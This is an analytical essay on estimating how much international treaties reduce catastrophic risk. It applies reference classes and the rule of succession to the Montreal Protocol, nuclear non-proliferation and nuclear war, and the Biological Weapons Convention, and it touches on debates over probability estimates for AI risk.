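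The problem was unusually manageable. Paul Young, who led a 2021 study of what the Protocol prevented, told Gizmodo that the treaty dealt with a few chemicals from a few companies and that replacements were readily available. The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and from the early 1990s a fund helped poorer members pay for the switch. By contrast, countries make voluntary pledges under the Paris climate agreement of 2015 and face no punishment if they fall short, as the atmospheric scientist David Fahey points out in E&E News' *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*.

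It is less clear that the replacements were ready before the treaty. Dugoua (2021) found few patents or scientific articles on CFC substitutes before 1987 and no upward trend. The number then rose compared with similar industrial molecules that had no connection to ozone. A later, more cautious estimate still put the increase at about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. If companies had been hiding finished research until the treaty created a market, there would probably have been a single burst of patents, but the rise lasted. As late as 1987, the largest producer, DuPont, told Congress that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. A forecaster in 1986 who counted only problems with substitutes already available might have left CFCs out.

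To estimate how much harm the Protocol prevented, scientists simulate a "world avoided". They choose a path for CFC production, calculate how much chlorine it would put into the atmosphere, model the resulting chemistry, winds and temperatures, and compare the result with a run that uses actual and expected emissions. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) ran such a simulation for *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* and found that global ozone fell 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. In the simulated 2065, the midday summer sun at middle northern latitudes burns fair skin in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

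One limit of the atmospheric model is that its ocean temperatures do not respond to the extra CFCs, which are greenhouse gases. But the assumptions about future CFC production matter more. Newman and colleagues assume that production grows by 3% a year from 1974, which multiplies it almost fifteenfold by 2065. That is much slower than the growth of 12–17% a year before 1974. An earlier simulation by other researchers assumed 5–7%, and it reaches a given level of chlorine around 2002, about 17 years sooner than the simulation with 3% growth.

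Both paths assume that nobody reacts. In the simulation by Newman and colleagues, Molina and Rowland's warning never comes, and manufacturers go on expanding for decades while the ozone disappears. That is very different from a world in which only the 1987 talks failed. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. If the talks had failed and governments had waited until 2020, with 17% of the ozone gone, to ban CFCs separately, the treaty would deserve credit for preventing a loss nearer to 17% than to 67%. Newman and colleagues say that nobody can predict how high CFC levels would have gone, and they offer their simulation partly as a range of levels to choose from.

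Economists have tried to work out what countries would have done without the treaty. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in early CFC cuts. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with national self-interest, so the treaty may have changed little at first. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, replied that their analysis relied largely on imputed emissions figures, which showed larger cuts than countries reported to the United Nations. This criticism weakens the case that the early cuts were voluntary, and Dugoua's patent data suggest that the treaty made later cuts cheaper. The Protocol was therefore probably a success, but the simulations give an upper estimate of its effect.

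### From a count to a probability

A common way to turn past cases into a starting probability is the rule of succession, which dates from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

starting probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before any cases were observed, and that each case is an independent draw. It effectively adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a handful of cases cannot produce a probability of 0 or 100%.

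One reasonable reference class for a new agreement on a dangerous technology is the five fields outside trade and finance in the review by Hoffman and colleagues. None showed a measurable effect, so the rule gives 1/7, or 14%. Another reasonable class is arms control agreements with verification requirements. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), there have been only two major ones outside the nuclear field since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members later abandoned. Counting the first as a success and the second as a failure gives 2/4, or 50%.

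| Reference class | Successes | Cases | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty fields outside trade and finance | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| All six treaty fields | 1 | 6 | 25% |
| Verified arms control outside the nuclear field | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| The same, plus the Montreal Protocol | 2 | 3 | 60% |

If a successful treaty would halve a 10% risk, a 14% chance of success lowers the expected risk by 0.7 percentage points, and a 50% chance lowers it by 2.5. The choice of reference class therefore changes the treaty's expected benefit by a factor of about 3.5.

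Both figures are uncertain. The 14% counts each field of treaties as one case, so it is the chance that treaties in a new field would have a detectable average effect. A single treaty can succeed in a field where most fail. The 50% depends as much on the two imaginary cases as on the two real ones, and both real cases could be judged successes or failures. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed the stockpiles they had declared, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Members of the European treaty destroyed tens of thousands of heavy weapons before the treaty collapsed. The estimate would range from 25% if both treaties count as failures to 75% if both count as successes.

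If the reference class includes the Montreal Protocol, which people think of because it succeeded, it should also include forgotten environmental agreements. The Protocol's success also doesn't prove that a low starting probability was wrong, since events with a 14% chance happen about one time in seven. Richard Stolarski, a NASA scientist who worked on the simulation with Newman, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Protocol to work as well as it has.

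### Weighting the classes

A forecaster can weight each class of treaty by how closely it resembles the proposed agreement, rather than picking one class. Incentives are probably the most important point of comparison. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of a trade treaty exchange concessions, so each can withhold something from a member that cheats. A government gains little in this way when another country respects human rights. In disarmament, inspection matters so much because every state wants to be sure that each of the others has complied. A treaty that asks countries to act against their interests, with no concessions in return, will probably end up like the World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international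 recruitment* reports that, after four years, most informants in four rich countries said the code had caused no significant change in policy or regulation.

Outsiders can detect cheating more easily under some agreements than others. After 2012, unreported production raised emissions of one banned CFC, and scientists noticed the rise by measuring the air. A secret laboratory or a piece of software leaves no such trace. Yet Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from transparency and oversight clauses, probably because detection deters cheating only when it has consequences. In arms control no outside authority can punish a state, but other states can respond by building the weapon themselves, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out. That threat is weaker if the cheat expects to gain a decisive lead first.

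The number of parties also matters. In the interview with Nautilus, Poirier says that treaties with fewer than about five countries seem to do better than very large ones. The Montreal Protocol worked even though every country in the world is a member, partly because so few companies made the chemicals it restricts. For a dangerous technology, the relevant number is how many states or companies could cause the catastrophe by themselves.

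Suppose ten states propose to ban a new weapon. A cheat would gain a military advantage, and inspectors could find large factories but not small laboratories. A forecaster might score each class from 0 to 1 on its resemblance to this proposal and multiply the scores. These scores are invented:

| Point of comparison | Fields outside trade and finance | Verified arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 0.5 | 0.8 |
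| Ease of detecting cheating | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Number of parties | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Weight (product of the three) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Arms control gets twice the weight, so the blended probability is (14% + 2 × 50%) / 3, or 38%. If the forecaster decides that small laboratories make the ban much harder to verify than past arms control, and lowers the arms control detection score from 0.5 to 0.2, the blended probability falls to 30%. Multiplying the scores lets one serious mismatch nearly rule out a class. Averaging the original scores instead would give 34%.

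The blend always lies between the base rates it combines. If the proposed ban were harder to verify than the treaties in either class and gave states stronger reasons to cheat, its chance of success could be below 14%, but no choice of weights would produce a figure that low. The forecaster would have to lower the figure by judgement and explain why.

### Can AI have a reference class?

Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of reasoning fails for human extinction caused by AI. They concede that the difference from other events is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a single correct reference class. But they think none of the classes people have tried for AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They argue that a government that restricted AI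 based on such an estimate could not justify the restriction to those it would harm, such as companies that benefit from openly released models. They add that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

This is a strong objection to using a base rate for the catastrophe itself. It is a weaker objection to using the record of treaties, because governments have signed agreements, kept them and caught one another cheating before, and the same governments would negotiate over AI. But even a treaty that everyone obeyed might fail to prevent a loss of control, and past treaties provide very little evidence about that. A base rate can help estimate the chance that states comply, but how much of the risk compliance would remove has to be estimated another way.

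Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of the essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, raised a different difficulty. He argued that companies make AI systems controllable as part of making a good product, so it is unrealistic to imagine AI development without any safety work. If so, there is no clear baseline for estimating the combined effect of all safety work. This is less of a problem for a specific treaty, because the baseline includes the safety work companies ordinarily do.

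The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts on one. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a rule costing $20 billion would halve the chance of it. The rule pays for itself if the risk is above 0.4%. A government that accepts these figures and rejects the rule purely because of its cost is acting as though the risk were lower than that.

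The reply shows that avoiding numbers does not avoid the judgement, but it does not make any particular number reliable. We can also infer less from it about the government's beliefs than it seems. A government that rejects the rule might think the risk is 1% and that the rule would remove only a tenth of it, or it might object on grounds of liberty, whatever the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible, so a government can adopt them without settling on a figure. Another reader of the newsletter, Aryeh Englander, answered that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Englander added that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is hard to claim with confidence if nobody can estimate that risk. They put the burden of proof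 on those who want to restrict freedom, but that is a principle about legitimacy and does not make their own prediction more certain.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that stated probabilities also let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. The argument holds for questions that resolve soon, such as whether states will sign a treaty by a given date, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of AI milestones. The argument does not hold for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them.

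Officials may not need a precise probability for a decision like the one about the $20 billion rule. They can publish the 0.4% threshold, with the costs and effect they assumed, and ask whether the evidence puts the risk clearly above or below it. If informed people's estimates range from 1% to 10%, they all imply that the rule is worth its cost, despite wide disagreement about the danger. Estimates ranging from 0.01% to 10% would fall on both sides of the threshold, and averaging them would hide the disagreement about whether the rule is worthwhile.

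## What the nuclear record supports

Governments have tried for decades to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states and to prevent their use. The record provides much more evidence about the first aim. Several states have acquired nuclear weapons and many others could have but didn't, so there are cases to compare. Nobody has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, so any estimate of how often this happens has to start from decades without a case.

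### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy told a news conference that he saw the possibility of 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations in the 1970s. At the time there were four: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Today there are nine, with the addition of China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Dozens of other countries have the money and skill to build a bomb, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS.

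Kennedy was describing a possibility he plainly wanted to prevent, so his figure of 25 was closer to a warning than a prediction. The gap between 25 and nine therefore doesn't measure how well governments did.

The main response was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Members other than the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they open their nuclear facilities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). More than 190 countries have signed. Only North Korea has left, and no country has produced a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's inspections.

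Sceptics reply that states joined because they did not want a bomb, so the treaty did not change their behaviour. Supporters say that inspections make secret programmes easier to discover, and that the operators of civilian nuclear plants press their governments to stay in good standing. They also say that some governments may never have started a programme because they expected inspectors to find it. Those cases would be the treaty's biggest success, but they would leave no record for historians to study.

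Statistical studies have not settled whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 quantitative studies found less proliferation among members, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The essay rates a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu as the most advanced. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. The estimated yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a relative reduction of 83%.

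Matching can only adjust for what researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. The data therefore can't separate members that never wanted a bomb from members that wanted one, joined under pressure from allies, and then found that inspections stood in their way, or from members where a new government wanted one and regretted the promise it had inherited.

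A hidden difference in ambition between treaty members and non-members seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because it would have to be very large. Suppose ambitious states pursue a bomb in 10% of years and unambitious ones in 0.5%, whether or not they belong to the treaty. A treaty with no effect would still yield Fuhrmann and Lupu's two figures if 65% of non-members and just under 7% of members were ambitious. The share of ambitious states would have to be nearly ten times as high outside the treaty, even after matching. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also suggest that only a large hidden bias could reverse their finding. A smaller bias could still mean that the true reduction is well below 83%.

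Factors other than the NPT also held states back from building nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* points to American promises to use nuclear weapons to defend allies, and to the cost and difficulty of making enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb. Both restrained proliferation before the treaty existed and continued to do so afterwards.

### Cheats, holdouts and states that gave up

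The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* notes that India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty and that it did not stop them from getting nuclear weapons. The members that broke their promise are more worrying for anyone designing an agreement. CSIS lists five that pursued weapons covertly: Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea.

Of the countries under inspection, Iraq came closest to building a bomb undetected. After the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces found a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Arms control experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. Until these discoveries, inspectors had mostly checked the sites that governments declared. The IAEA responded by committing to look for undeclared sites as well, and in 1997 it approved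 a stronger inspection agreement that 133 countries had concluded by the time of the essay. The IAEA still largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007.

One of the five, North Korea, built a bomb. It left the treaty three years before its first test in 2006. For a state determined to cheat, one in five is a more relevant figure than one in 190, and a much less comforting one. Even that figure makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because a war interrupted Iraq's programme and an air strike destroyed Syria's facility. Inspectors can tell other governments when to act, but those governments have to be willing to use sanctions or force.

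South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Belarus and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, and Brazil, Sweden and Switzerland abandoned their nuclear efforts. According to International Policy Digest's *Is the NPT Irrelevant?*, the reasons ranged from financial help for Belarus and Ukraine to a change of regime in South Africa. Including South Africa, six states built their first weapon between 1964 and 2025, or about one a decade.

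Efforts to limit the existing arsenals are faring worse. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. President Trump had declined President Putin's offer to observe the treaty's central limits for another year and said he would instead seek a wider agreement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. American officials have accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American testing.

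The end of New START is good evidence that relations are poor, but it is harder to say how much the loss of the treaty's limits should, by itself, raise the estimated risk of war. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, warns that we often don't know whether measures such as cutting arsenals lower the overall risk, since a war that looks less destructive might also become more likely.

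### Eighty years without an attack

No nuclear attack occurred in the 80 years from 1946 through 2025. The rule of succession, applied earlier to treaties, gives a yearly probability for an attack of (0 + 1) / (80 + 2) = 1/82, or about 1.2%.

That figure depends partly on the rule's starting assumption that every yearly rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Few people in 1946 would have thought a yearly risk above 50% was as likely as one below it. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more of the starting weight near 0 and 100%. This is equivalent to adding half an imaginary attack and half an imaginary quiet year to the record, which gives 0.5/81, or about 0.6%. Both estimates use the same evidence, so the factor of two between them comes entirely from the assumptions.

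Calculating an upper bound on the yearly risk doesn't require a prior. If the yearly risk was p, the chance of 80 years in a row without an event was (1 − p)^80. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%, so at any higher constant rate, the record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. For any record without events, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound, which here gives 3.75%.

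Under the rule of succession, the chance of at least one attack in the next 20 years is 20/101, or about 20%. Compounding 1.2% over 20 years would give 22%, which is slightly too high because each further year without an attack would lower the estimate for the years after it. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance is about 10%.

Starting the count in 1946 also leaves out 1945, the only year in which a country used nuclear weapons. Including it gives 2/83, or 2.4%, double the first estimate. There is a decent argument for excluding 1945, since the United States then had the only bombs and faced no nuclear retaliation, but an analyst should disclose that choice.

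These calculations all assume that every year carries the same risk, independent of the other years. But the number of nuclear states has grown from one to nine, arsenals have risen and fallen, and relations between the main rivals have gone through long good and bad spells. A bad year makes another bad year more likely. Much of the danger may also have come in a few short bursts. Scouras points out that the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* resets every few years to show how near it thinks the world is to disaster, implied that risk was declining in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis.

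Two people who managed the Cuban missile crisis gave very different estimates of how dangerous it was. Soon afterwards, Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at up to 1 in 100 when he wrote about it 26 years later. Neither knew that a Soviet submarine had come close to firing a nuclear torpedo, although they may have allowed for dangers of that kind.

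If the risk was 0.1% in each of the other 79 years, the average over all 80 years was about 0.5% using Kennedy's lower figure for 1962, or about 0.1% using Bundy's upper figure. Their disagreement over a couple of weeks changes the average nearly fivefold. Neither average describes the coming year very well, because that year's risk will depend mostly on whether there is a crisis.

### What a model of false alarms adds

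Since the record contains no nuclear attacks, researchers study events that might have led to one. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) compiles 60 such incidents, perhaps the largest collection at the time.

A bare count of incidents adds little. Suppose 60 incidents were spread over the 80 years and none led to an attack. The rule of succession gives a 1 in 62 chance that the next one will. At 0.75 incidents a year, that makes 1.2% a year, the same figure we started with. The count does limit how dangerous the average incident could have been, because 60 in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of passing without an attack if each carried a risk above about 4.9%. To learn more, an analyst has to work out what kept each incident from leading to a war.

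Baum and colleagues set out the different ways a nuclear war could start, but they gave no probability because they thought that would take more detailed analysis than one paper could hold. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) had earlier modeled one of these ways in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimating how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed that the other had already done so.

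The model follows an alarm up the American chain of command. When satellites or radar show a possible launch, operators hold a first conference to check it. If a second type of sensor also shows a launch, they hold a threat assessment conference. If they have high confidence in the threat, they call a missile attack conference, in which the president has to decide whether to fire before the incoming missiles arrive. The president may have up to half an hour, or almost no time if the missiles seem to come from a submarine near the coast. During a crisis, the standard of evidence drops, and a first-stage alarm may reach the president if operators can't explain it in time. Barrett and colleagues assume that the Russian system works roughly the same way.

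| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0–6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three serious crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| First-stage false alarms | 43–255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Second-stage false alarms | None or two a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Nuclear terrorist attacks | A range of rates | A 2005 survey of security experts |

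Barrett and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of values from these and other ranges. The yearly probability of an inadvertent war had a mean of 2% and a median of 0.9%, and 90% of the results lay between 0.02% and 7%. About half the mean came from the rare weeks of crisis. In a second version, which assumed that leaders never believe an alarm when relations are calm, the mean fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%. Terrorist attacks that resemble a missile strike contributed very little in either version.

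The model is most useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed that the other was doing so, leaders would have longer to check an alarm. The median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, or to 0.5% if only one country moved its submarines. If both took their forces off high alert half of the time, and neither could tell when the other had done so, the median would fall to 0.5%. These are large reductions for measures that don't require giving up any weapons. But a country that trusted the submarine agreement might be more exposed to a surprise attack from close range, a danger the model leaves out.

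Some of the inputs were already about thirty years old, because the American command stopped releasing its false alarm figures in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues think their estimates of crises and terrorism are probably too high, but that the model may still understate the total danger because it omits many ways for the system to fail. They also compared their results with the 37 years without a nuclear war since about 1975, when they take the modelled systems to have been in place. A yearly risk above 8% would make that record unlikely. By 2025 the period without one had reached 50 years, which lowers that limit to 5.8%. The chance of avoiding war for those 50 years would have been less than 3% at a yearly risk of 7%, the top of their range, and 64% at their median.

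### Luck or safeguards?

This kind of model depends most on the chance that a leader who receives a convincing false alarm will fire. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one occasion when such an alarm had reached a leader. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket rising off Norway that looked as though it might be a Trident missile from an American submarine. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Yeltsin considered an immediate nuclear response and decided against it.

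The disagreement is over whether that was a lucky escape or the last safeguard doing its job. A simplified calculation, much cruder than the full model, helps to show this. The American records imply about 0.86 second-stage alarms a year. If Russia had as many, the two countries had about 63 between 1975 and 2012. One reached a leader, so the rule of succession gives each new alarm a chance of 2/65, or about 3%, of reaching one. That leader did not fire, so the same rule gives a 1/3 chance of a launch when an alarm reaches a leader. Multiplying 1.7 alarms a year by 3% and then by 1/3 gives a launch risk of about 1.8% a year.

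The estimate depends heavily on the 1/3, which is based on one decision by one person. If a leader in calm times would fire in response to only one alarm in a hundred, the estimate drops to about 0.05%.

The same arithmetic shows how someone should revise their estimate on first hearing about the Norwegian rocket. Before that, they would think that no alarm had ever reached a leader, so they would give each alarm a 1/65 chance of doing so. With no leaders' decisions to go on, they would put the chance that a leader launches at 1/2. Those figures give a 1.3% chance of a launch each year. Learning of the incident raises the estimate to 1.8%, because the evidence that an alarm can reach a leader outweighs the evidence that Yeltsin chose not to launch.

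Someone with different views about leaders could reasonably conclude the opposite. Suppose they had thought it equally likely that leaders always fire at a convincing alarm or that they never do. The incident would rule out the first possibility, and their estimate of the chance that a leader fires at the next such alarm would fall to zero. People who attribute these escapes to luck tend to think the outcome depended on one person's mood and could easily differ next time, while those who credit safeguards think it revealed something stable, such as a deep reluctance to start a nuclear war on the word of a radar operator. A single escape can't show which view is right. Several escapes, with different people in charge and different things going wrong, would favour the second, provided that whoever compiled the list of incidents didn't look only for escapes.

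### Would anyone be left to count?

A more general worry about learning from disasters that did not happen is that if a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on history will therefore underestimate such dangers. They mainly discuss natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In their example, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Only one in 11 of the worlds that still have people has had an eruption, so the true chance is 5.5 times the rate among those worlds.

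The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, each with a 50% chance of an eruption, and 1,000 quiet ones, each with a 10% chance. On both kinds, the inhabitants survive one eruption in ten.

| What happened | Dangerous planets | Quiet planets | Share that are dangerous |
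|---|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 | 36% |
| An eruption with survivors | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| An eruption with no survivors | 450 | 90 | 83% |

The 5.5 comes from the column of dangerous planets, where only 50 of the 550 inhabited ones have had an eruption. But the inhabitants don't know which kind of planet they are on. Only 550 of the dangerous planets are still inhabited, compared with 910 of the quiet ones, so being alive is itself evidence of living on a quiet planet. These two effects cancel, and people who find no eruption in their past should put the chance that their planet is dangerous at 36%. A Martian who watched from a safe distance, and could have seen the planet die, would reach the same figure.

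Thomas compares this to tossing a coin. Someone who sees 1,000 tails in a row should conclude that heads is very unlikely, even if a head would have killed them, because their beliefs should depend on the evidence they have.

The reply needs a premise that some philosophers reject. Thomas holds that people should match their confidence to the known chances, without adjusting for how the outcome affects the number of people who ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world imply that this number does matter, so Thomas expects the premise to be controversial. But it seems sensible for a coin toss, and it would be odd if it failed for volcanoes.

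The dispute makes little difference for nuclear war. Scouras finds no credible scenario in which a nuclear war kills everyone, and the survivors of a smaller war would certainly have recorded it. Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, their formula gives only a small correction for events that people usually survive. With a yearly risk of 1.2% and a 90% chance that humanity survives a war, the true risk would be about 1.1 times the apparent one.

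The LessWrong discussion *we live in the luckiest timeline* extends the worry to wars that leave survivors. A war that killed half of humanity would leave half as many people to look back on it, so a randomly chosen person would be less likely to find such a war in their past. If we replace humanity's chance of survival in the formula with the share of people who survive, the correction is a factor of about two. Thomas's reply applies here too, since dangerous histories would contain fewer people to begin with. Even if we reject that reply, the correction is no larger than the gap between the two priors for the 80 quiet years.

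### Old forecasts against events

Some expert estimates of nuclear risk cover periods that have already ended. In 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 security specialists for the chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. According to Williams and colleagues, the median answer was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten. No such attack had occurred by 2015, or by the end of 2025.

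This does not show that the specialists were wrong, because something with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen. Someone who started the decade thinking a ten-year risk of 5% and one of 20% were equally likely should have ended it only 54% confident in the lower figure. The individual answers are more informative than the median. They ranged from 0 to 100%, with an odd cluster at 50–59%, and only 18 people chose the most common range, 1–9%. Those who answered 100% were certainly wrong. Scouras observes that when answers are this scattered, most of the respondents must have been wrong, whatever the true probability was.

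The survey's design probably made its estimates less reliable. Participants gave no reasons for their answers, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that the list of answer ranges pulled the estimates upwards, since people tend to spread their answers across the options they see. About 79% of respondents expected any attack to come from terrorists, so the survey is a poor measure of the risk of war between states, which treaties between nuclear powers are supposed to reduce.

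Other surveys asked about periods that have not yet ended. In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 11 nuclear experts how likely it was that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047, and their median estimate was 29%. A group of 23 non-experts gave 30%, so expertise made almost no difference. In 2015 a research group called PS21 asked 50 national security experts for the chance of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War. Williams and colleagues report the median as 5% in one place and 6.8% in another, with different deadlines, so it would be unwise to rely on either figure.

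Spread evenly over the years, the Lugar median is about 2.2% a year and the Tetlock median about 0.7%. The absence of an attack since then fits the lower rate slightly better. But if both rates were constant and equally credible at the start, it would take about 190 years without an attack to become 95% confident in the lower one. Checking old forecasts can rule out the most extreme estimates, but it does little to distinguish between moderate ones.

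### The base rates

| Event | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Another state builds a nuclear weapon | About one a decade | Six states from 1964 to 2025 |
| A nuclear attack of any size | 0.6–1.2% a year, probably below 3.7% | None in 80 years |
| An inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war | 0.3–0.9% a year | Medians of the model by Barrett and colleagues |

The last row leaves out the model's mean of 2% because it is higher than both estimates in the second row, which cover all kinds of nuclear attack. An inadvertent war is only one kind, so it can't be more likely than all kinds combined. Anyone who uses the model alongside the historical rate should probably stay towards the lower end of the model's range.

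There has been no nuclear attack since 1945, so the record offers no direct rate for a nuclear war that kills many millions. An analyst has to multiply the rate for any nuclear attack by a judgement of how likely an attack is to escalate that far. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2045, or roughly 0.24% a year. Combined with the historical rates for any attack, that estimate would imply that between a fifth and two-fifths of nuclear attacks grow that large.

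These rates also come from a world that already had deterrence, hotlines, inspections and, for most of the period, arms control treaties. They can serve as the baseline risk for estimating the effect of a new measure. Suppose the yearly risk of any attack is 0.9%, and inadvertent war between the United States and Russia makes up a third of it. Moving both countries' submarines back, which cut the modelled risk of inadvertent war by about two-thirds, would lower the total to about 0.7%. The rates don't show how much the existing arrangements reduce risk, because there is no 80-year record without them for comparison. New START has already lapsed, and if several of these arrangements lapse together, the record may be a poorer guide to the next decades than its length suggests.

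## What the biological record supports

Efforts against biological dangers have taken more forms than efforts against nuclear weapons. Governments have banned biological weapons, health agencies have tried to eradicate diseases, scientists have agreed to refrain from certain experiments, and laboratories have tried to contain the pathogens they study. Some of these efforts clearly succeeded or failed, so an analyst can count those outcomes as well as the years without a catastrophe.

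### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. It forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but nobody inspects members for compliance. The Soviet Union would not consider on-site inspection until 1986 at the earliest, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Cross (2021) recounts that the American negotiator called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement".

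The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the expansion to about 1972, the year the treaty opened for signature. The Atlantic Council puts the programme's workforce at around 60,000. When the United States and Britain protested in May 1990, Ken Alibek, an official of the programme, brought a written denial to the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov. Karpov replied that he knew none of it was true, according to CISSM (2013). President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russian officials went back to denying it after Vladimir Putin came to power.

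The violation lasted about twenty years, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from scientists who worked in the programme, some of whom defected. According to CISSM, at least half a dozen other countries also decided to develop biological weapons between the agreement of the treaty and the end of the 1980s. The ban therefore didn't stop such programmes from spreading in its first fifteen years.

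The record later improved. A presentation by the US Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021) noted that no public report showed any country running a large programme, although the United States could not confirm that all the old programmes had ended. The Soviet Union had collapsed and Iraq had lost a war by then, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the treaty.

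The treaty's effect on attacks is harder still to judge. Japan attacked Chinese cities with plague during the Second World War, and nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack on that scale since. *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015) summarises a review in which W. Seth Carus found that smaller incidents have been more common than many people realise, but that their effects have been limited. The NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear and biological threats, credits the treaty with helping to deter countries from acquiring these weapons. Large attacks may also have been rare because the weapons are difficult to make and use, or because few people have wanted to use them.

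The Soviet case counts against giving the treaty most of the credit. Soviet leaders had biological weapons and were violating the treaty, yet they never launched a mass attack. Fear of retaliation, or doubt that the weapons would be useful in war, explains that restraint at least as well as the treaty does. The treaty may still have helped by strengthening the stigma against use.

There was no mass attack in the 30 years before the treaty either, from 1946 to 1975, which supports the same conclusion. Given those 30 quiet years, the rule of succession gives a 31/81, or 38%, chance that the next 50 would also be quiet if the treaty did nothing. If the treaty halved the yearly risk, the chance rises to about 56%. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the treaty did nothing or halved the risk should now be 59% confident that it halved the risk. That figure is generous because it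 attributes every helpful change after 1975 to the treaty.

Which explanation is right matters because a record that depends on the weapons being hard to make will stop being a good guide if they become easier to make, as some forecasters expect to happen with AI. The presentation also found relatively little evidence of past terrorist interest, but the level of interest could change faster than a treaty can be revised.

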